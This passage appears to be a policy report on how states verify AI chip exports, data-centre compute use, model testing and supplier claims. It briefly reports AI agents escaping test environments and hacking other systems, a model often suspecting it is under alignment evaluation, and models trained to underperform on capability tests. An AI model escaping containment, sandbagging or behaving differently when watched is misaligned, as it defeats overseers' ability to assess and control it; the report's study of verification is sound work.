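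The purpose for which a customer buys chips is harder to check. Under BIS guidance, exporters may need a licence if they know that a customer will use the chips to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An exporter can compare the customer's declaration with what it knows of the customer's business, and would have good reason to question a small furniture importer that ordered 5,000 AI processors. This comparison is less useful for a real cloud company, because almost any use of AI would fit its business. Someone would need to run checks inside the data centre to find out what the company's chips compute, and the host state has more power there than the exporter.

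Some US rules already combine these checks. A January 2026 rule, for example, set conditions for certain chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. BIS needs reliable counts of the chips shipped to both markets to enforce that limit.

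### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, but chips are made in a small number of factories. A verifier would record the chips at a known starting point, such as when they leave the factory, and then track them with cameras, inspections or on-chip checks.

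A chip registry would give each chip an identity number and track it from fabrication to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to the accounting that inspectors use for nuclear material. The chips in use, in storage, in transit and destroyed should add up to the number produced. If a factory made 100,000 chips and the registry accounts for only 99,500, the verifier needs to look for the other 500.

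The first number is the hardest to verify, because many chips on a wafer don't work. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large AI chips on each. If 70 per cent of the chips work, it has produced 420,000 working chips. By reporting 65 per cent, it could hide 30,000 of them from an inspector who only counted wafers. That is more than Japan plans to use for its Noetra cluster.

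Test results, packaging records and supplies of high-bandwidth memory could expose the lie. If each processor used eight memory stacks, the hidden chips would need 240,000 stacks from another company, perhaps in another country. Figures from South Korea's memory makers could therefore provide an independent check on Taiwanese production, if both governments agreed to share their data. The companies would probably resist, since production yields and customer orders are valuable secrets.

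A new registry would also be missing the millions of AI chips that companies have already sold, and factory inspections can't locate them. The owners of those chips would have to declare them, and the verifier would need on-site inspections to check the declarations.

### What the designer's state and the fabricating state can each do

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so neither government can do all the verification alone.

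The United States is better placed to locate chips after export. The chip designer controls the approved system software and could update it to add a delay-based location check, even on many chips that customers already own. US export law also still applies when a buyer resells a chip abroad. But for production figures, the US government relies largely on company records and on factories under another government's jurisdiction.

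Taiwanese officials could count wafers in those factories, compare production with orders, and require TSMC to identify who is behind each order. They would need Nvidia's help to make an Nvidia chip respond to a landmark server.

Customer checks at the factory matter because some buyers design their own chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. Huawei designs its own AI chips, so a location feature in Nvidia's software wouldn't have helped. TSMC and the Taiwanese authorities were best placed to find out who the customer was.

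A state that makes chipmaking equipment can monitor the machines instead of the chips. The Netherlands, for example, can ask ASML how many machines it has sold, where it installed them and which ones it still services. Analysts can use the number of machines and their speed to estimate the most wafers a country could process, but not how many chips it actually makes. This matters most for China's own chips, because location systems run by American chip designers don't cover them.

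### The Chip Security Act and the agency that would enforce it

The Chip Security Act would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced American AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The Business Times reported the next day that the House's final version of the bill contained the act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The act was not yet law as of 9 December.

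The defence bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act aims to block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that the new equipment controls exempt foreign companies' existing factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK.

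The most detailed public account of how the Chip Security Act might work is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga drafted in June, before the final negotiations. It would give the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips. The department could choose among periodic on-site audits, regular written confirmation from a trusted company that still controls the chips, delay-based checks, and other methods that give significant confidence. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. A law that took effect in December 2026 might therefore lead to landmark servers for delay-based checks by the end of 2027, or only to more written confirmations and periodic audits.

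The draft would also allow the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The mechanism requirements would not apply to a company that only fabricates chips, but the department could still ask it for information for this record. The draft doesn't direct the department to apply any of this to chips inside the United States. The record could help catch smugglers, but it would be far from a global chip registry because most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States.

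In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the March version. It calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced, so an operator might have time to move chips in or out before inspectors arrive. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long for a fast-moving technology. She says she has no legal experience, but the June draft keeps the word "periodic" and the one-year deadline. Commerce could fix both problems by making the audits unannounced and acting before the deadlines.

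BIS may struggle to do even the basic work. Avellar says its budget is relatively small and its technology outdated, and doubts that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would fully close the gap. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would require about ten more full-time employees and $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Those employees would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't mention a team of overseas inspectors.

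Private auditors could fill part of the gap. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that BIS accredit companies to check exported chips and penalise any that fail to carry out their approved plans. IAPS estimates, with high uncertainty, that three employees could start the programme in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. The auditors would compete on efficiency, which would keep costs down but tempt them to do as little as BIS would accept. BIS would therefore need to repeat some of their inspections itself.

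### Objections from chipmakers and importing states

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's own staff seem to have been more confident. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says company representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account does fit the technical literature, which treats the basic method as established. "Untested" is a fairer criticism than "infeasible", because the published accuracy figures come from research networks and small trials, not from large numbers of exported chips whose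 owners may want to cheat.

Supporters can cite two cost estimates, one from Brass and Aarne and one from the Congressional Budget Office, which expects the act's private-sector mandate to cost companies less than $214 million a year. The office's figure covers requests for information from companies that don't need an export licence. The office doesn't count new licence conditions as mandates, so its figure leaves out much of what Nvidia and its licensed customers might spend on the checks.

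Chipmakers also fear losing sales. Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better verification would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report, *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). All three develop location technology and acknowledge that they would benefit. Their argument depends on Washington relaxing its rules for chips it can locate. Huizenga's draft calls for a Commerce Department report on that possibility but doesn't guarantee looser rules. The draft also includes a waiver if the requirements burden American competitiveness too heavily and enough alternative foreign chips are available.

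Another objection is that any new remote function could give hackers a way in. A delay-based check needs only a limited function, since the chip signs a short reply and doesn't have to reveal its data or accept commands. The risk would be greater if the designer could also disable the chip. The technical outline suggests that chips could slow down or switch off after failed checks, but only once the system had proved accurate and secure. Otherwise, a network fault might stop a hospital's or a bank's computers.

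Importing states may see the same checks as foreign surveillance. Scher and Thiergart reply that an on-chip check can reveal a chip's general location without giving inspectors access to the building. This answers the concern well for the delay measurement alone, but much less well for a US government record that links every exported chip to its user. Huizenga's draft directs the department to be flexible where a country has data-privacy or data-localisation laws, but does not specify how. An importing government could ask for more, such as a local body that runs the landmarks and passes on only the result for each chip.

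China objects to all three measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its protest in July, when Congress moved to add them to the defence bill. The complaint about supply chains applies more to the two measures that restrict sales than to location checks, which still allow lawful sales. But Beijing, like any buyer, has reason to ask whether a location check could later become a means of control. Huizenga's draft says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. That wording doesn't forbid the department from requiring either under other powers.

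## What can states that host data centres or frontier developers verify?

A state that exports chips can see little of what happens to them once they are running in another country. The host state can still send officials into the data centre, but what they learn there depends on who controls the model. For example, Abu Dhabi's Stargate cluster will be on Emirati territory, but the weights of any OpenAI model running there will belong to an American company. A frontier developer's home state may be unable to inspect chips abroad, but its law still applies to the company and its staff. The United States hosts both data centres and frontier developers. Most other countries host at most one of the two, and the checks open to them differ.

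### What a host has to establish

Baker and colleagues' approach starts with a confidential declaration in which a data centre's operator reports which clusters it owns and what it used them for. The verifier then has two tasks.

Verifying how AI chips are used involves two tasks. The first is to check that declared uses are accurate and compliant. A declaration is accurate if it describes the work the chips did, but that work may still be forbidden. For example, an operator might truthfully report training data that contains prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody notices. The second task is to check that there are no undeclared uses, on either declared or hidden clusters.

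A host state is well placed to look for undeclared uses. Its officials can count the chips in a declared building and meter the electricity. They also have a good chance of finding hidden clusters on its territory, since a large data centre normally needs building permits and a grid connection. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a data centre's design during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities, so that nobody can add a secret room. But the host can't rule out that the same company has another cluster abroad. It will also struggle to judge compliance when this requires access to the model, which the developer may refuse.

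These checks are meant for large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Below that level, inspectors would have to check small clusters and even consumer devices, and their measurements might not distinguish a small violation from noise. A host state that is worried about a few people briefly misusing a model needs other tools.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that now or in the near future, verifiers can check the amount of computing power and how it is divided between training and inference. Harack and colleagues were more cautious in 2025. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about data-centre computations but probably could after five years of serious effort. They assumed a rival state determined to cheat, so a host that only wants a rough picture of a commercial tenant's activity can start sooner.

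### Six layers of evidence

Each of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe, which they call layers, could in principle cover both declared and undeclared uses.

| Layer | Evidence | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and model that a chip used | The chip designer and the operator |
| Network taps | Samples or fingerprints of the data that machines exchange | The operator, and sometimes the makers of network equipment |
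| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | The operator, who must also supply declared jobs for re-running |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports from staff | Staff, and an operator that lets them meet the verifier |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts and declarations | Staff and their employer |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacked systems | Nobody at the site, but the state needs a capable agency or ally |

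Chip features give the most direct view of a computation, but a host usually has little influence over the companies that design them. It can require an operator to switch on existing features. Flaws in these features may be impossible to fix, because engineers often can't change hardware after manufacture. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies in 2024. They also calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

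Network taps can be added to existing data centres, and their price depends on where they go. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that the upfront cost of taps between a data centre and the outside world would be less than 0.01 per cent of the site's value. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but much of the equipment connecting the chips is proprietary or packaged with them, so its makers would have to redesign it. A tap can read the traffic only if the operator leaves it unencrypted or shares the key.

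A host state has more control over sensors than over any other technical layer. It can put an electricity meter on each server without help from Nvidia or OpenAI. But officials then have to infer what a chip did from measurements taken outside it, and these inferences have wide margins of error.

Verification layers that rely on staff are harder for a state that only hosts data centres to use, because many of the people who know most may live elsewhere. A developer state can reach a model's researchers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. In a country that only hosts the chips, the local witnesses are mainly technicians, guards and building contractors, who might notice an undeclared cluster or someone tampering with a sensor but probably wouldn't know what data a model was trained on.

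To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues would have the company send all relevant employees to regular meetings at an office that the verifier controls. If every visit lasts equally long, the employer can't tell who reported something. Interviews could take place during the same visits, with questions limited to an agreed list so that they aren't used to collect trade secrets. Both methods will weaken if AI systems take over so much of the work that a violation needs only a few people.

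Intelligence agencies can help find hidden sites, but they are poorly suited to a host that wants to attract foreign companies, because a company that discovered the spying might leave. Their findings are also hard to show to a third country without exposing the source.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting compares the work that a cluster could have done with the work its operator declared. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips provides 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the declared jobs account for 6.5 million, the remaining 0.7 million are nearly 10 per cent of the total, equivalent to 972 chips running continuously for the whole period.

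Some of that is probably idle time, because chips break down, wait for repairs and stand unused between jobs. The meters on the servers can show which hours were idle, so the verifier should subtract those first.

The rest may come from the verifier's own estimate, because nobody can simply look up how long a job should take. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier calculates how many operations the declared jobs required and converts them into time:

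chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on useful work. It ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, and is commonly around 50 per cent in training. The verifier assumes a high value because an efficient operator could otherwise finish early and use the spare time in secret.

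Suppose the verifier assumes 50 per cent but an honest operator achieves only 45. The declared jobs filled all 7.2 million hours, yet the formula gives 7.2 × 45 ÷ 50 = 6.48 million. A difference of five percentage points would explain the whole gap.

The estimate can also be wrong in the operator's favour. At 55 per cent utilisation, the operator would have finished the declared jobs in about 5.9 million hours and had 1.3 million to spare, almost twice what the verifier calculates. Baker and colleagues suggest two other methods, which a verifier could use as cross-checks. One estimates the number of operations from the chips' power use, and the other tests whether the pattern of power use over time matches the declared job.

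The verifier can then estimate what someone could do with the missing hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly an H100 at 40 per cent of its peak, 0.7 million chip-hours amount to about 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Hiding a training run of that size would take about ten such months, or fewer with newer chips. One month's gap would be more than enough to adapt an existing model to a forbidden purpose, or to run an unapproved model for a small group of users.

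The location of the missing hours also matters. If every machine is missing a little time, the likely cause is ordinary overhead or a poor estimate. If 972 neighbouring chips drew full power all month without a declared job, the host has reason to ask the operator for an explanation. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose escalating from requests for clarification to a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks and a temporary pause of the cluster. A host would be wise to agree these steps with operators before the first dispute.

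The 6.5 million hours that seem to be explained need checking too. An operator could declare the same job twice or submit code containing calculations that the chips never ran. It could also claim that it used spare chip time for something other than AI. Baker and colleagues remark that an AI company would look suspicious if it claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. A smaller claim might not, so the verifier needs a way to test whether the declared work happened.

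### Re-running a sample of the work

The most direct test is to do some of the declared work again. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system for this that engineers could add to existing data centres. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and Cankaya published it partly to invite corrections. For a model answering users' requests, the system works as follows:

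1. Taps on the links between a group of servers and the outside world convert the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
2. The verifier and the operator both receive the hashes. Only the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them.
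4. The data goes into a sealed facility inside the operator's own site. It contains at least three separate computer systems, trusted respectively by the operator, the verifier and a third party.
5. Each system repeats the declared computation, compares the answer with the record, and checks whether the work obeyed the rules.
6. If the systems agree, they release a very short result, such as confirmation that the sample passed.

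Random selection limits the number of records a verifier has to check. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies 1 per cent of the records, and that 3,000 checks do the same for 0.1 per cent. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. In the earlier example, an operator who wanted to hide 0.7 million hours behind invented jobs might have to falsify about a tenth of the records, and 50 random checks would have a more than 99 per cent chance of exposing that.

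The formula assumes that re-running a false record always reveals it, but Baker and colleagues describe ways an operator might avoid detection. For example, the operator might submit training code that copies finished weights from a data file instead of calculating them, or join parts of different training runs and present them as one. Verifiers can make these methods harder to use by requiring a random starting point and a random order for the training data, but researchers have done only limited testing of these defences.

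An honest operator can also fail a check. If the operator can't produce data that matches the hash, it has failed outright. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job, recorded a setting wrongly or had a technical fault. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the additions can change the result slightly. The operator therefore has to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together.

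*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes that the verifier measure how well a permitted computation predicts each token that left the building. The better the prediction, the less room the outgoing text has for the results of a secret job. The paper also offers three ways to keep the data confidential: the operator can repeat the work inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can repeat it inside one that the operator controls, or the operator can supply a zero-knowledge proof.

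This method requires someone to keep the data long enough for the verifier to sample it. That is difficult when the data is sensitive, such as medical questions or government documents, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they will store nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records for only a few days, storing them in the customer's own country, or letting large customers hold their own logs. A host state with strict privacy laws may have to amend them before it can use this method.

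### Why a host might volunteer

A host may want such checks even if no treaty requires them, because they could reassure the countries that supply its chips. Delay measurements can show that a chip is still in Abu Dhabi, but not whether a restricted company is renting it to train a military model. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, argues that importers of American chips could show that they comply with export controls by verifying that they use the chips as stated. The UAE has already accepted limits on its work with China in return for chips. Sampled re-runs would let it give Washington evidence of how those chips are used without showing its customers' files to American inspectors. Washington would have little reason to trust a result produced only by Emirati machines, so it would probably ask for a system of its own in the sealed facility.

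Foreign customers have different worries. A German bank that rents computing in the Gulf might fear that the operator will read its data, or that the developer will secretly replace the model the bank pays for with a cheaper one. Ruiloba Portilla expects that customers would be more willing to use foreign data centres if they had proof that neither was happening. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a student research project and is based on incentives rather than observed sales. A host could test it by asking its largest customers what evidence they would accept and whether it would affect their contracts.

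A host also has reason to check for violations because it may be blamed for them. When a violation comes to light, other states will want to know whether the customer, the cloud company or the host government was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest that those states could reasonably expect a host to detect violations on its territory sooner than an international verifier would, and might treat its failure to report one as a sign of complicity. A host that had not checked would find it hard to defend itself against that suspicion.

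### A neutral place to run the checks

Sensitive checks need computers that neither side can secretly control. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre run by a third country or an international body. The prover and the verifier would both inspect it and monitor it continuously, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. The prover would bring in its data, and the hashes recorded earlier would show that it had not altered anything. The computers would run the verifier's secret tests, give both sides the result and delete the data. Each side might also keep the right to wipe the machines if the other tried to seize them.

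The parties would have to negotiate where to put the centre, since each would feel safer with it on its own territory than on the other's. Harack and colleagues therefore favour a neutral state, or several centres in different countries so that no single host could win concessions by threatening to close one. They expect the host to gain little power, but hosting could still give a small, widely trusted country a role in verification that its position in the AI supply chain would not.

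Cankaya would prefer to put a checking facility inside every monitored data centre, so that not even encrypted secrets have to leave the site. But each facility adds a place where the verifier's equipment handles the operator's secrets, and even a leak of a few bits could matter. Cankaya leaves open whether a few shared centres would be safer. The answer may depend on the country. A host with two very large data centres could guard a sealed facility in each, but one with dozens of smaller sites might find a shared centre easier to protect.

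Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, although nobody has publicly shown how to secure such a centre against the most capable states. They call its feasibility a major crux for AI verification. A domestic version would be less demanding. A regulator could build its own centre and invite companies and civil-society groups to inspect it, to show them that its compliance checks can't expose business secrets or personal data.

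### Testing a model without seeing it

A state that hosts a frontier developer can ask the company to let it test a model. Confidential computing lets the two sides run the test without the company revealing the model's weights or the state revealing its questions, as OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute demonstrated.

The company may still fear that testers will use questions it can't read to extract the weights piece by piece. Baker and colleagues answer that the agreed program can forbid the test from reading individual weights and release as little as a single "pass" or "fail". The testers also need to know that they received the model the company actually uses. They can record a hash of its weights during the test, but somebody then has to check that the data centre is running weights with the same hash. If the data centre is abroad, the developer state needs the host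 state's help to complete its own test.

Automated tests will also miss things that an experienced person would notice. Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors examine selected material when a result is unclear. Microsoft and Huawei have accepted something similar, letting governments study their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But an assessor's memory can't be wiped afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors could report only one yes-or-no answer per judgement, and that some might have to stay out of government and AI company jobs for several years, which would be a lot to ask of people with such scarce skills.

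Neither hardware nor assessors can guarantee that tests reveal everything the model can do, because a developer could train it to perform badly on tests for dangerous abilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes guarding against this as a very difficult open problem. A verifier might look for evidence of such training in the developer's records, but that is hard to do without exposing the developer's methods.

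Petrie and colleagues also suggest how a host state and a developer state could share control. They propose sealing AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks and encrypts everything going in and out. A developer could then send its model to approved chips in another country. The host could use the model privately without the developer later being able to take it away, and the developer would know that nobody could copy the model or remove its safeguards. The proposal requires new hardware that can withstand attack by a state, so a host can't yet ask for it in a contract.

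### Who has access today, and on what basis

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code.

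These powers apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. They come more from Europe's importance as a customer than from its data centres or developers. The act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

That second exemption, for research, may soon matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such tests outside the law's scope, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission's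 powers are weakest before a model's release, when its developer may already be using it internally.

The British and American institutes have relied mainly on developers' consent. In 2023, the British government said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that its new institute would not be a regulator. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced agreements that gave its AI safety institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. That institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The US government can legally restrict a model, as it did in June 2026 with an export-control directive against two of Anthropic's models, but an order to withhold a model from foreigners doesn't give officials a right to examine it.

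Voluntary access can be extensive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 with its cyber safeguards switched off. The institute also tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, this model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so even extensive access may not produce reliable evidence of how it will act later.

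Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

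Anthropic likens its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The daily work may well be similar, but bank examiners have legal powers and report to a public authority, while these assessors don't work for a government and were admitted by agreement with the companies. Officials can read what the assessors publish, but they can't send them to investigate a particular suspicion and may not see what the company has redacted.

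A developer state that wants to rely on this evidence could pass a law that requires companies above a certain size to admit accredited assessors, protects those assessors from dismissal over their findings, and entitles a public body to the unredacted reports. The British government could apply such a law to Google DeepMind's work in London, but would need Google's agreement or American help to have the same AI model assessed in a data centre in the United States.

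## What can states that mainly buy AI verify, and when can they rely on others?

A country that neither makes AI chips nor hosts a frontier developer still has some bargaining power as a customer. Kenya can't order a foreign company to admit assessors, but a Kenyan ministry can refuse to sign a contract until the company agrees to provide evidence. Suppose the health ministry wants to buy an AI service that answers patients' questions in Swahili and English. It would need to check four claims:

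- the model that answers is the one named in the contract;
- the supplier doesn't keep patients' data or move it elsewhere;
- the model behaves acceptably in both languages and in the work of a clinic;
- the supplier won't change the service without telling the ministry.

### Asking for evidence in the contract

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls government purchasing the fastest lever available. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023, would have agencies require evidence with every AI system they buy, showing which limits were checked, by what method and with how much uncertainty. The US government is one of the largest buyers of AI, so suppliers have good reason to comply. A single Kenyan ministry has much less influence, so it would do better to buy jointly with other ministries or choose an open-weight model, which several competing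 suppliers can offer.

A ministry can ask its supplier for a component list, also known as an AI bill of materials. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) proposes that the supplier list each model's name, version, licence, original developer and parent models, along with a hash of the weights. The list has similar entries for datasets, and a separate inventory covers the ordinary software around the model. If researchers later discover a fault in a widely used model, the ministry can quickly find out which of its services depend on that model.

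A component list is only the supplier's own statement. It shows what a service contains but not how it behaves, and it may omit the origin of the training data, which many large developers treat as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record such gaps explicitly. The ministry should also specify the entries it wants, because the G7's cybersecurity agencies have published 48 suggested fields but made none of them mandatory. If a supplier refuses to hand over a list, the contract could at least require it to keep the records and answer specific questions, which would make a false answer a breach of contract.

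### Checking which model answers

A supplier can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights. A supplier's settings can also change the answers, so some of the 11 may have been honest.

If the supplier's chips support confidential computing, the ministry can ask for an attestation, the signed hardware record described earlier. The record should contain the hash of the weights and a public encryption key whose matching private key never leaves the attested program. The ministry encrypts its questions with the public key, so only that program can read them. If the record didn't include this key, a supplier could present a genuine record from one machine and answer the questions on another.

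Where attestation isn't available, the ministry can test the answers themselves. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a method that needs only the returned text and a copy of the promised model's weights. A ministry could use it as follows:

1. The contract names the exact model version and its hash, and lists the settings that the supplier may use, including any standing instructions it adds to each question.
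2. The ministry obtains a reference copy of the model from its developer, checks the hash and runs the copy on a computer that the supplier doesn't control.
3. The reference copy answers practice questions under each permitted setting, so that the ministry learns how many unusual answers an honest service would give.
4. The ministry sends the supplier about 200 new questions. They should resemble ordinary traffic, because, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, a dishonest supplier could otherwise recognise a test and reroute it.
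5. The ministry uses the reference copy to calculate how improbable each answer is.
6. It counts the very improbable answers and compares the total with the limit from step 3.
7. If the total is too high, it repeats the test with fresh questions and asks the supplier for an explanation before alleging a breach.

In step 5, the ministry gives each token a surprise value *s*, which is higher the less likely the reference copy was to choose that token. It also calculates the average surprise *H* that the copy's own choices would produce at that point, and their variance *v*. It adds these up over the whole answer:

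z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √Σv

For example, if an answer has a total surprise of 260, the expected total is 200 and the variances add up to 225, then z = 60 ÷ 15 = 4. An answer from the promised model usually scores near zero, and the test counts every answer that scores above 3.

This is harder because honest suppliers use different settings for "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Changing the temperature shifts all the answers together, while a secret substitute produces a few that stand out. Mei and colleagues therefore first find the temperature at which the scores average roughly zero, then count the scores above 3.

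The researchers tried the method on 26 honest services, each offering one of two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. For Gemma answers of ordinary length, the limit was five unusual answers in 200. With that limit, the test caught practically every simulated supplier that sent a tenth of its requests to a cheaper Gemma model. Each test cost less than $0.16 in supplier fees and took two to eight minutes on one AI chip. The practice answers in step 3 cost extra. The published tests used English and Chinese, so the Kenyan ministry would have to prepare its own in Swahili.

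False alarms were rare for most suppliers, but the highest rate was 6.9 per cent. At that rate, an honest supplier tested every month would have a nearly 60 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a second failed test before acting would cut the chance of a false accusation to about 0.5 per cent each time. The test also needs a complete list of permitted settings. When Mei and colleagues left out a common setting that discourages repetition, the test flagged Qwen's own developer in 27 per cent of trials with short answers.

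Passing the test doesn't prove that the supplier kept to the contract. The result covers only the sampled questions, so the supplier could use another model the next day. The test also missed some substitutions. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release running on its developer's platform, the test detected it in at most 7 per cent of trials with longer answers, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of those answers. Three services using heavily compressed Qwen weights passed almost every time, so a contract that forbids compression needs a different check.

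The ministry can't use this method for closed models because it has no copy of the weights. It could instead record a fingerprint of the model when the service starts. Bruckner makes one by asking a model the same everyday question many times and measuring how often it gives each one-word answer. A later change in that pattern would be a reason to investigate. However, the first fingerprint is only as trustworthy as the service it came from, and Mei and colleagues cite research in which suppliers could forge fingerprints. For a closed model, attestation is much stronger evidence.

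### Checking that data are not kept or moved

The contract can require the supplier to provide deletion records, a list of subcontractors and storage sites, and access for an auditor. These make it easier to find patient data the supplier has kept through carelessness, but they can't prove that it has kept none, because there may be copies in places the auditor didn't check.

It is better if the supplier never has the data in readable form. Harack suggests importing states could buy AI services that provably cannot retain any data. Someone the ministry trusts would first read the program that handles the questions and confirm that it neither stores nor forwards them. The hardware would then attest that this exact program was running, and the ministry would encrypt its questions so that only the program could read them. If an American court ordered the supplier under the CLOUD Act to hand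 over patients' questions, the supplier would have only encrypted copies.

This arrangement requires the inspector to read every update as well as the first version. It also prevents suppliers from keeping questions for a while, as they often do to investigate misuse or fix faults, and some may refuse to run a service they can't monitor. The ministry could offer to keep those records itself and show the supplier extracts when something goes wrong.

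The delay measurements that exporters use can show roughly where a chip is, but not where copies of the data are. Verifying a promise to keep data in Kenya therefore also requires evidence that no readable copy leaves the program.

Confidential computing may not withstand attacks by a great power, as Harack warns, but it is probably adequate for most questions to a clinic. A defence ministry would be safer running an open-weight model on its own computers, which would also let it check the model's hash directly. But it would then need its own chips, engineers and good security.

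### Testing local languages and public services

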